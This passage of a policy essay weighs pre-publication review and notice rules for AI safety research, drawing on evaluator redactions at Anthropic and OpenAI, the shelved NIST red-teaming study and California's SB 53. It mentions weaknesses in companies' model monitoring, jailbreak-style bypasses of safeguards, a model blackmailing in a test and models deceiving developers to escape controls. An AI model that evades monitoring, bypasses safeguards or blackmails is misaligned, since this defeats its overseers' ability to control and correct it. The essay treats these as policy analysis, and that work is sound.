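These studies concern lawsuits, software flaws, germs and closed accounts. None measured the effects of a review or notice rule for AI papers. No one appears to have surveyed a representative group of AI safety researchers about how such a rule would change what they study and publish. Park, in *Research on legal risk experiences*, was seeking people to interview about legal risks under American and British law. Those interviews could add detail but would not show how common each effect is.

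A funder could run a direct test without waiting for a legislature.

1. Applicants who want to test AI products each submit three project ideas, in order of preference, before they hear about any rule. This leaves a record of work that they might later decide not to begin.
2. The funder assigns them at random to one of four groups. The first follows no extra rule. The second gives the affected company 30 days' notice, and the company promises not to sue or close accounts. The third gives the same notice without the promise. The fourth sends its drafts to a reviewer who can refuse publication.
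3. An independent archive keeps a dated, confidential copy of each first draft. If a dangerous flaw goes unpublished, the archive warns the company.
4. Two years later, assessors who don't know which group each project belonged to check which ideas went ahead, what the researchers published and when. They also compare each paper with its first draft for missing names, numbers or warnings.

The study would have to be large to detect a modest effect. If researchers normally published 70% of projects and a rule cut that to 60%, the funder would need about 360 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Detecting a drop to 50% would take only about 95 per group. Most funders could therefore detect only a severe effect, unless several of them pooled their grants.

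A grant condition also can't reproduce the fear of a large fine or a criminal charge. If a legislature passed a rule, it could make the effect easier to measure by first applying the rule only to products with more than a certain number of users. Researchers could then compare papers on products just above and just below that threshold, from before and after the rule took effect.

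## Safety findings that companies and agencies already vet

Many AI safety findings already go through a reviewer before the public sees them, usually the company that built the system or the agency that commissioned the work. Either may look bad if the finding comes out. Nobody has yet tested a review or notice rule on AI papers, so the behaviour of these existing reviewers is the closest available evidence of what a reviewer with power over safety research would do.

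### Evaluators who depend on a company for access

From mid-August to late October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Much of the evidence exists only inside the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, reprints METR's list of what it saw, which included scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. In a few cases Anthropic considered information too sensitive to share even with METR, and the interviews left out some subjects.

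METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) sets out the terms of publication. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended heavily on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

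The public version still includes METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can follow the part of the argument based on benchmark scores, but not the analysis of bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or computing power, that might slow progress. METR found no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but its understanding changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. That is a good reason to want other experts to check the analysis, which the redactions prevent them from doing.

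Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, explained further in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to develop AI faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought the company had made the right choice.

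The second reason resembles MIRI's argument for restricting findings about algorithms, and it may be sound. But a method that would help a rival catch up is, on this view, dangerous, and it is also a valuable trade secret, so an outsider can't tell which consideration led to a particular redaction. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and nobody independent of the company could overrule its redactions.

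The redactions did not hide METR's criticism. On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers a report Anthropic had issued in August. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares the public and private versions of the risk report. In public, Anthropic described a significant speed-up of its research that had not yet reached a doubling. Its private central estimate was just under two, and it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

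The public version of Anthropic's statement left out some of the company's doubt. Readers learned of this because METR had seen both versions and could publish the comparison. The public statement wasn't false, and Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

An earlier review shows how redactions can make a company's safeguards look better than they are. In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* considered whether Anthropic's models might cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. But examples withheld from the public led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason for withholding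 them, since examples of failed monitoring could help somebody evade it.

Redactions mattered less in an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models. METR (2025) read the full and redacted versions and found the redactions justified on balance. In May 2026, METR (2026) published both its original criticism of another Anthropic report and an updated review, and said it expected the company to revise the public text.

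### The terms that evaluators accept

The terms of these reviews vary widely, even at the same company. According to a Reuters report published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the negotiations went on. In October it gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, in an arrangement separate from the study of research speed.

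The table compares that arrangement with four others. It draws on METR and NDTV for Anthropic, and for OpenAI on The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluation | What the company can remove or block | What the evaluators can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
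| METR's team inside Anthropic, since October 2026 | Narrowly defined details, but not findings about risks, incidents or practices | METR can dispute a redaction in public without revealing what it covers |
| Anthropic's lowest tier of access, which includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio | The whole publication, since evaluators need approval | The published terms mention no right to discuss redactions |
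| METR and Redwood Research's test of OpenAI's monitoring, July and August 2026 | Sensitive information, in what was already only a broad summary | They could not disclose redactions independently |
| Apollo Research's work inside OpenAI, under an agreement signed in November 2026 | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

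Anthropic's lowest tier involves pre-publication review with a veto, set by contract rather than by law. SecureBio is reviewing Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons under this tier, and that is the subject where a veto is easiest to justify. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after the review.

OpenAI received a 61-page report from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood, while the public got a summary. OpenAI told the nonprofits it had repaired every weakness affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. The company could use the findings without making them public, but keeping them secret prevented other companies from checking whether their own monitoring had the same faults.

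Apollo's newer terms are better for readers, but Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, but readers may not learn what the employee said.

Evaluators may also soften their findings without being asked, because they want to be invited back. METR accepts donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but it discloses on its website that they give it access and let it use their models for free. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledges that its relationships with the four companies it studied shaped the report. The companies received a week's notice and had no right of approval, so this is unusually direct evidence that giving up a veto doesn't remove a company's influence. However, Anthropic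 expanded METR's access in October, after METR had publicly criticised Anthropic's work.

Some safety information would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes that a trusted outsider read such information and report reasoned conclusions to everyone else. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that this approach is limited because the science of losing control of AI is too young to have settled methods, and nobody can develop safety standards from judgments they can't examine. An auditor can check a company's books against established accounting rules, but an AI evaluator often has to invent the test as well as apply it, so readers need to see the evidence to judge whether the test was any good.

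### A government evaluator

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government and doesn't need companies' money, but it depends on them for access to models before release because it has no legal power to demand it. At its launch, it said it would publish selected results and hold back proprietary, sensitive or security-related details. Its first published results, in May 2024, covered five models under code names, so readers couldn't tell whose safeguards had failed. That November, the institute and its American counterpart published a joint test of a model they named, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

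The detailed contracts behind the institute's tests don't appear to be public, so it is unclear whether a company can demand redactions or whether the institute may tell readers about them. METR's terms are easier to judge because METR publishes them. A company can also avoid the British review. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). A public evaluator that relies on voluntary access may therefore still have a reason to keep companies happy.

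### Researchers inside the companies

Company employees usually have less freedom to publish than evaluators, because their employer owns the work. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to release papers. Papers on generative AI that managers considered strategic had to wait six months, and authors often had to persuade several colleagues that publication was worthwhile.

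One employee told the newspaper that DeepMind had stopped research showing Google's Gemini model to be less capable or less safe than its rivals. The employee said DeepMind had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked hostile. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers about security flaws, and said it routinely published them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws. DeepMind said its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

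If the employee was right, neither decision had anything to do with danger to the public. The only evidence for them is one anonymous account, which the person close to the company partly contradicts. There is better evidence for the six-month wait, which was mainly commercial. Unlike the wait in coordinated disclosure, it gave Google time to use an idea before its competitors did.

The dispute at OpenAI concerned economics rather than safety in the narrow sense. In December 2025 Wired reported, citing four people, that the company had become reluctant to publish research on how AI might harm the economy. At least two members of its economic research team had left partly for this reason. One was Tom Cunningham, whose farewell message described a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that OpenAI should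 build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was itself putting the technology into the world. A spokesperson said the team rigorously studied both disruptions and benefits. The public accounts don't appear to identify a particular paper that managers blocked.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024, had made the milder complaint that the company's limits on what its staff could publish were too restrictive. Brundage had helped write OpenAI's policies and thought it reasonable for companies to set some limits.

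David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and accused the industry of carelessness, but his departure doesn't clearly belong with these earlier ones. The part of his statement that thezvi reprints in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* criticises the culture of AI companies, not the suppression of a finding. thezvi also considers the safety report that Robinson wrote for OpenAI's Astra model deeply alarming. If it is, a good deal of bad news made it through the company's review.

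Companies have a commercial reason to be less candid than that. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4 model had often resorted to blackmail in a fictional test, and many people reacted with alarm. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, a Fortune newsletter reposted by Today Headline, suggested that other companies might disclose less to avoid the same reaction. It noted that OpenAI had released one model without a safety report and that Google had published a report weeks late. The reaction to Anthropic's report can't have caused either, because both happened before it. The newsletter's concern is plausible but remains untested.

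### The unpublished US study

In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, trying to make several AI systems misbehave. NIST, the US standards institute, ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an organisation that evaluates AI. The systems included Meta's Llama language model and products from three smaller companies, whose representatives also took part. The researchers found 139 new ways past the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

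NIST finished a report on AI risks but never published it. People familiar with the matter told Wired that officials had held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025) says the report was one of several NIST documents on AI that officials withheld for similar reasons. A former employee said that publishing such studies had already been very difficult under President Biden. NIST and its parent, the Commerce Department, declined to comment.

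If these accounts are right, officials expected the new administration to object and acted without waiting for an order, which is a chilling effect inside the government. One participant blamed political hostility to work on diversity. Another theory is that the government had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction. The exercise itself is very unlikely to have been the problem, because the administration's own AI plan called for the same kind of testing in July 2025.

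Officials may have withheld the findings partly because publishing them could be dangerous, though none of the reported explanations mentions this. A list of 139 working attacks could help people misuse the systems, so withholding those details might have been reasonable. But the researchers had also found that parts of NIST's guidance on AI risk were too vague to use, and officials could have shared that with other testers by publishing a version without the attacks.

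The cases at NIST and the companies are good evidence that reviewers can hold back safety findings for political or commercial reasons, but they aren't enough to estimate how often this happens. Reporters rarely write about a paper that a company approved without changes, and they can't write about a blocked paper if nobody tells them about it. METR's reviews are more informative because its terms let it mention the redactions, but they cover only a handful of reports by one evaluator. Some of the material missing from those reports was probably a real secret that a disinterested reviewer would also have removed.

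A government rule on publication would come after these decisions. It could delay or stop a paper that a company was willing to release, but it wouldn't make the company release one it had already blocked. If an agency like NIST were the reviewer, a paper might have to satisfy both the employer's commercial interests and the agency's political ones.

### What the law protects

Whistleblower and incident-reporting laws are the main legal checks on this vetting, but they weren't written for research findings. The best-known such law for AI is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and some of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

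SB 53 forbids these companies to retaliate against certain employees who report a danger. It has four important limits.

- The specific protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An economist usually wouldn't qualify, and neither would an outside evaluator.
- The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
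- The employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or people within the company who have the power to act. The provision doesn't protect a researcher who posts the finding online or gives it to a newspaper.
- It protects the person who reports a danger, but doesn't require anyone to publish the evidence.

An Anthropic safety researcher who believed the company was concealing evidence of a catastrophic danger could go to the attorney general, but a DeepMind researcher who published an unflattering comparison with a rival after managers had shelved it would probably have no protection.

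The duty to report incidents is narrower still. Companies must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident involve actual harm. An incident can also be a model deceiving its developer to escape the developer's controls, but not if an evaluation was designed to bring out that behaviour. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap. A weakness that METR discovers in a monitoring system wouldn't usually be an incident. The state also keeps individual reports out of its public records system.

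SB 53's rules on publication come closer to covering research. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security or the public. If it does, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless made reasonably and in good faith. Readers therefore get something like the notice of redactions that METR negotiated, but only for the company's own documents and not for every paper its researchers write.

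The EU's whistleblower directive protects more people, including contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. It can also protect someone who goes public, for example if the authorities fail to act on a report or if the danger is imminent. But the person must reasonably believe that somebody has broken the law, and a company often breaks no law by declining to publish a safety finding.

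Since 2012, US law has protected most federal employees who reveal the suppression of research, if they reasonably believe the suppression conceals a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In the case of the NIST study, an official who thought the unpublished attacks left people in serious danger might have qualified, but one who merely thought the report useful probably wouldn't have. Anyone can also request the report under the Freedom of Information Act, though the agency might refuse by arguing that it was an unfinished draft.

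## Which objections carry over to AI research, and how a rule could meet them

Whistleblower and incident-reporting laws rarely cover research findings, so a legislature that wanted more control over how people publish them would need a new rule. Opponents would probably repeat the objections made to rules for newspapers, medical research and encryption. Most of these objections apply to AI research, though several matter much more for a veto over publication than for a duty to give notice.

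| Objection | Where it arose | Does it carry over? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague standards | *Stanford v. Sullivan* | Yes | Experts don't agree on what counts as a dangerous AI finding |
| Reviewers who restrict too much | *Stanford v. Sullivan* | Yes for a veto, hardly for notice | Someone who only receives a notice can't refuse permission, though they may sue |
| Penalties too small to work or large enough to chill | *Mosley* | Partly | Most researchers gain less than a newspaper by breaking the rule, but a fine that a company ignores could ruin a student |
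| Loss of timeliness | *Freedman*, *Mosley* | Less than for news | Most papers are still useful a month later |
| Leaks from the notice | China's rules on software flaws | Yes, often more strongly | The notice may contain a working method |
| Evasion by publishing abroad | The fission papers of 1939, *Spycatcher* | Yes, more strongly | A paper posted in one country is available in all of them |
| Favour to large organisations | The cryptography disputes of the 1970s | Yes | Lawyers and delays cost a student more than a company |

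Vagueness may be harder to fix in AI than in medicine. O'Brien and colleagues point out that two officials may both rate a capability's danger as "high" when one expects ten deaths and the other a thousand. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists pre-publication review among 28 ways to enforce an international ban on some AI research. Scher doesn't specify which research the ban would cover, and acknowledges that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict.

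Scher also guesses, with little confidence, that criminalising frontier AI research would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. But a penalty this frightening would also deter a student whose safety paper comes close to what the law prohibits, so it suits a ban much better than a rule meant to get safety findings published carefully.

Leaks are a bigger problem in AI research than they were in *Mosley*. Max Mosley would have learned nothing new about his private life from a newspaper's warning, but a notice about a failed safeguard may give its recipient a dangerous method. An office that collects such notices will also attract spies. O'Brien and colleagues found that AI companies already worry about reporting to the government because outsiders' security may be poor.

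Evading a rule is also easier for AI researchers than it was for nuclear physicists. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations in two 2024 language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100s (a common AI chip) provide. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. A rule on publication is easier to enforce than a ban on research because an author who breaks it openly leaves evidence, but by then everyone can read the finding.

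People with an institution behind them already had an advantage at the 1977 cryptography symposium, where professors presented their students' papers. In Math with Bad Drawings' *The Professor vs. the NSA* (2017), Martin Hellman of Stanford recalls the university's lawyer warning even him that "we can't go to jail for you". His students wanted to take the risk, but their parents intervened, so he gave their talks while they stood silently beside him. A student without a tenured co-author would have had nobody to give the talk.

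### Differences that favour a rule

A rule is easier to justify for AI research partly because a short delay usually matters less. News about an election is worth little after the vote, but a study of why safeguards fail usually loses little value in 30 days. Exceptions include a flaw that attackers are already using and a paper that bears on a bill about to come to a vote. The smaller loss doesn't settle the legal question, however. In *Stanford v. Sullivan*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered it immaterial that the restraint would not last forever.

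The possible harm is also far greater than an invasion of privacy, especially in biology. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that openness may not favour defenders there, and suggests letting trusted institutions work with sensitive AI systems through monitored online access. This supports restricting methods more than restricting results. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly distinguishes methods for drawing *more* dangerous abilities out of a system, which could be sensitive to share, from methods that only test for them.

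An author can sometimes publish a warning without the technical details, which is seldom possible with a news story. Google tried this in March 2026, after its researchers found that a quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much else, with a half to a third of the resources in earlier published estimates. According to Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, the company engaged with the US government and looked for a way to let others verify the result without showing attackers how to use it. It withheld the circuit, the sequence of operations the computer would perform, and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which is meant to convince readers that somebody has a method without revealing it.

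In *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits describes how it used a flaw in Google's proof to forge one of its own. Bischoff explains in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that the forged proof certified a circuit lacking a kind of operation the task requires. Google corrected the flaw in April. Its researchers also acknowledge in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) that the statement they proved reveals two features of their method.

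The secret didn't last long either. In June, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published a full design with similar performance in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). Bischoff writes that the method stayed secret for only a few days, which is hard to reconcile with the June publication date. By September, an open project had more than halved Google's combined figure for qubits and operations, according to *ECDSA.Fail* (2026). Craig Gidney, who designed Google's circuits, writes that the team had not expected the proofs to survive the year.

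Google's warning was still useful. Owners of cryptocurrency systems could start planning in March, and by July no quantum computer had even a tenth of the error-corrected qubits that the attack needs. But the method would be hard to copy for a biological finding. A program can check whether a circuit gives the right answers, but nobody can safely write one that checks whether a chatbot's advice would help someone make a pathogen. Readers would instead have to trust a person who had seen the evidence.

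### One finding under three rules

Suppose a university team finds that a widely used chatbot sometimes helps novices with a step in making a dangerous pathogen, despite its safeguards. The team's draft gives the failure rate, the prompts and some of the answers. The developer runs the model on its own computers and needs 21 days from receiving the draft to repair the safeguard.

Assume that under the veto, the reviewer has 45 days to decide, the team may not show anyone else the draft in the meantime, and the reviewer sends it to the developer on day 10. Under the other two rules, the team notifies both the developer and a government coordinator. The dates below follow from these invented figures.

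| | Review with a veto | 30 days' notice | Notice at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the draft on day 0 | The reviewer | The developer and the coordinator | Everyone |
| Developer finishes the repair | Day 31 | Day 21 | Day 21 |
| Users learn that the safeguard failed | Day 45 if the reviewer approves, otherwise later or never | Day 30 | Day 0 |
| Attackers can read the prompts | Day 45, or never if the reviewer removes them | Day 30, after the repair | Day 0, three weeks before the repair |
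| Where the paper is most likely to be lost | At the planning stage, at a refusal or during an appeal | During the wait, if the developer threatens the team | Before submission, if the university's lawyers object |

The best result under the veto would be quick approval of the paper with the prompts removed, which would warn users without giving attackers the method. But a cautious reviewer might also remove the failure rate, or refuse the whole paper. If the appeal followed the timetable in Stanford's contract, the team would wait 105 days before it could sue, and the student who ran the tests might have graduated by then. If the reviewer forgot to tell the developer, or decided not to, the fault would stay in the product the whole time.

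With 30 days' notice, the developer has the draft from the start, and the coordinator can warn other companies whose models may share the fault. The developer might obstruct the paper by closing the team's accounts before the last tests or claiming that the draft breaches its terms of use. The team might also agree to leave out the product's name to avoid a dispute. But if nobody goes to court, the team can publish on day 30 without the developer's approval.

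Thirty days is enough to repair this safeguard but not to prepare other defences. In O'Brien and colleagues' pathogen-design scenario, officials and DNA suppliers respond to the report by working on better screening of orders, but many more people may be able to build a comparable tool within 6 to 12 months. The university team could allow more time for such work by publishing on day 30 without the prompts and letting approved researchers apply for them.

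A rule that requires notice only at publication gives the paper the best chance of appearing and gives users the earliest warning. But attackers would have a working method for three weeks, unless the developer switched off all answers about biology while it made the repair. The team could still warn the developer privately a month before publication, and a careful team probably would, so a mandatory waiting period mainly changes what careless or hostile authors do.

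The ranking of the three rules changes if an attacker finds the prompts independently on day 10. Under 30 days' notice, the attacker can use them for 11 days before the repair. Under the veto, the attacker has 21 days because the developer hears about the fault later. Immediate publication also leaves users exposed for 21 days, but it gives the prompts to everybody who reads the paper instead of one attacker. A veto can therefore leave users exposed for longer than a notice rule if the reviewer is slow to tell the people who can fix the fault.

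If people were running downloaded copies of the model on their own computers, the developer couldn't repair those copies. A month's notice would achieve little, and withholding the prompts would be the only useful precaution. A veto could prevent an author who refused to withhold the prompts from publishing them.

### Design choices and their costs

A legislature could remove much of the vagueness with a narrow list of topics. The list might cover only working instructions for making a publicly available model help with named pathogens, or for breaking into a product in use. Following the Singapore Consensus, it could leave out ordinary test results. But a list misses dangers nobody has thought of. Officials who drafted one in 2024 might well have omitted the mathematical weaknesses that AI found in 2026. A list is also hard to keep narrow. Gidney observes that to keep one secret "you have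 to keep another", because the techniques that improve one quantum circuit improve others built from the same parts. An agency that restricted one method would have reasons to restrict related ones.

A fixed deadline, after which the author may publish, prevents officials from blocking a paper by doing nothing. Sometimes the deadline will pass before the flaw is repaired. An overworked agency may also object to everything on the last day to protect itself, so the deadline works best if an objection alone doesn't extend it. Scher suggests that automated classifiers could speed up review. They might be able to clear obviously harmless papers within minutes, but a person should decide on any paper they flag, since classifiers make mistakes and people can fool them.

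If the government still objects, the rule could require it to go to court, as in *Freedman*. This would make officials choose their cases carefully. But judges would have to decide technical questions in days, often from evidence the public can't see. A lawsuit also draws attention to the finding, as the *Progressive* case did. A student would still need a lawyer, so the rule would favour large organisations unless the government paid the legal costs of authors who can't afford them.

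An exemption for warnings that leave out the method would do most to protect safety disclosure. Authors could then say at any time, without advance notice, which product fails, how often and how seriously. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, asked for something similar after the cryptography rumours of November. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Calls for Better Disclosure of Cryptographic Advances* reports his view that researchers with a finding too dangerous to publish should at least name the affected algorithms and explain the scale of the problem. He complained that the alternative was a "toxic social game" in which people compete for access to leaks. Eurasia Review recommends short, updated statements that separate what is known from what is confidential and tell readers whether they need to do anything.

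The exemption has two drawbacks. Attackers can learn from a warning that a search is likely to succeed, and it may hint at where to look. Warnings are also hard to check, so a rival could damage a company with a false or exaggerated one. The coordinator could reduce the second problem by trying to reproduce each finding and publishing whether it succeeded. Because that would take time, the author should be free to publish the warning before the coordinator finishes.

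Someone independent of the developers should receive the notices and, under a review rule, judge the papers. O'Brien and colleagues want a coordinator whose funding and staffing don't make it beholden to anyone. Independent people who understand the work are hard to find. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the leading models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis, but the NSA also benefits from weaknesses in other people's systems. Most other experts work for AI companies or hope to. A new civilian office would probably have to pay well above normal government salaries, and for the first few years its staff would know less than the people they dealt with.

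A safe harbour for those who give notice is probably the improvement with the fewest drawbacks. O'Brien and colleagues describe a case it would have to cover. If a model can work out nuclear secrets, a researcher who gets it to do so might commit a crime merely by receiving or passing on the answer. They also mention testers who might have to make an illegal substance to confirm that a model's recipe works. A sensible law would protect the researcher who only asked questions, but not the tester who made the substance. However, some reckless people would send in a notice to gain immunity, and companies would lose a way to punish real abuse of their products.

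An expiry date of, say, three years would force the legislature to review the evidence again. This answers the fear that a rule for a few dangerous papers will grow into a general licensing system. But it would also discourage good people from joining an agency that might soon close, and discourage companies from building systems to comply. Three years may be too short to learn much, especially if the topics are narrow and few authors give notice each year. The provisions in *Henney* expired without a final ruling on whether they were constitutional. Restrictions on individual papers should expire even sooner. For example, withholding Google's design protected very little once Schrottenloher had published his.

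These choices can conflict. A narrow list makes the rule clearer but leaves fewer cases for the expiry review to examine. A short deadline protects authors, but a new, independent reviewer will need longer to reach a good decision. Most of these conflicts are milder under a notice rule, because the recipient of a notice doesn't have to decide whether the paper is safe.

### What drafting can't fix

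No national law can bind a foreign author, and regulators cannot reliably identify an anonymous one. A treaty would reach more countries, but authors could avoid it by publishing in a country that refused to sign. Automating research may make enforcement harder. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an international agreement exists, and notes that these systems are easier to copy and harder to detect than human researchers.

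Even under a well-drafted rule, reviewers would have to guess how soon someone else will find the same result and what readers will do with it. Better records would improve these guesses, but rare catastrophes leave too few cases to learn from. Someone also has to hold the dangerous details during the review, and strong security reduces the risk of theft without removing it.

Some deterrence will remain, because even a one-page form with generous protection gives a cautious student a reason to choose another topic. A company with a legal department will always find the form easier than a student will. In the United States, any waiting period also lets an author argue that the rule is a prior restraint. A narrower rule with a shorter wait would be easier for the government to defend, but the courts would still decide whether it is constitutional.

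The hardest objection to meet is that the public can't check a refusal. Officials can publish how many papers they blocked and on what general grounds, and a judge can examine the rest in private. But outside experts can't say whether a blocked paper was dangerous without reading it. VandeHei compares the NSA's unpublicised checks on unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime", and writes that it isn't entirely clear why the administration keeps them quiet. A statute could make the existence and rules of such a system public, but the reasons for its most important decisions would often have to stay secret.
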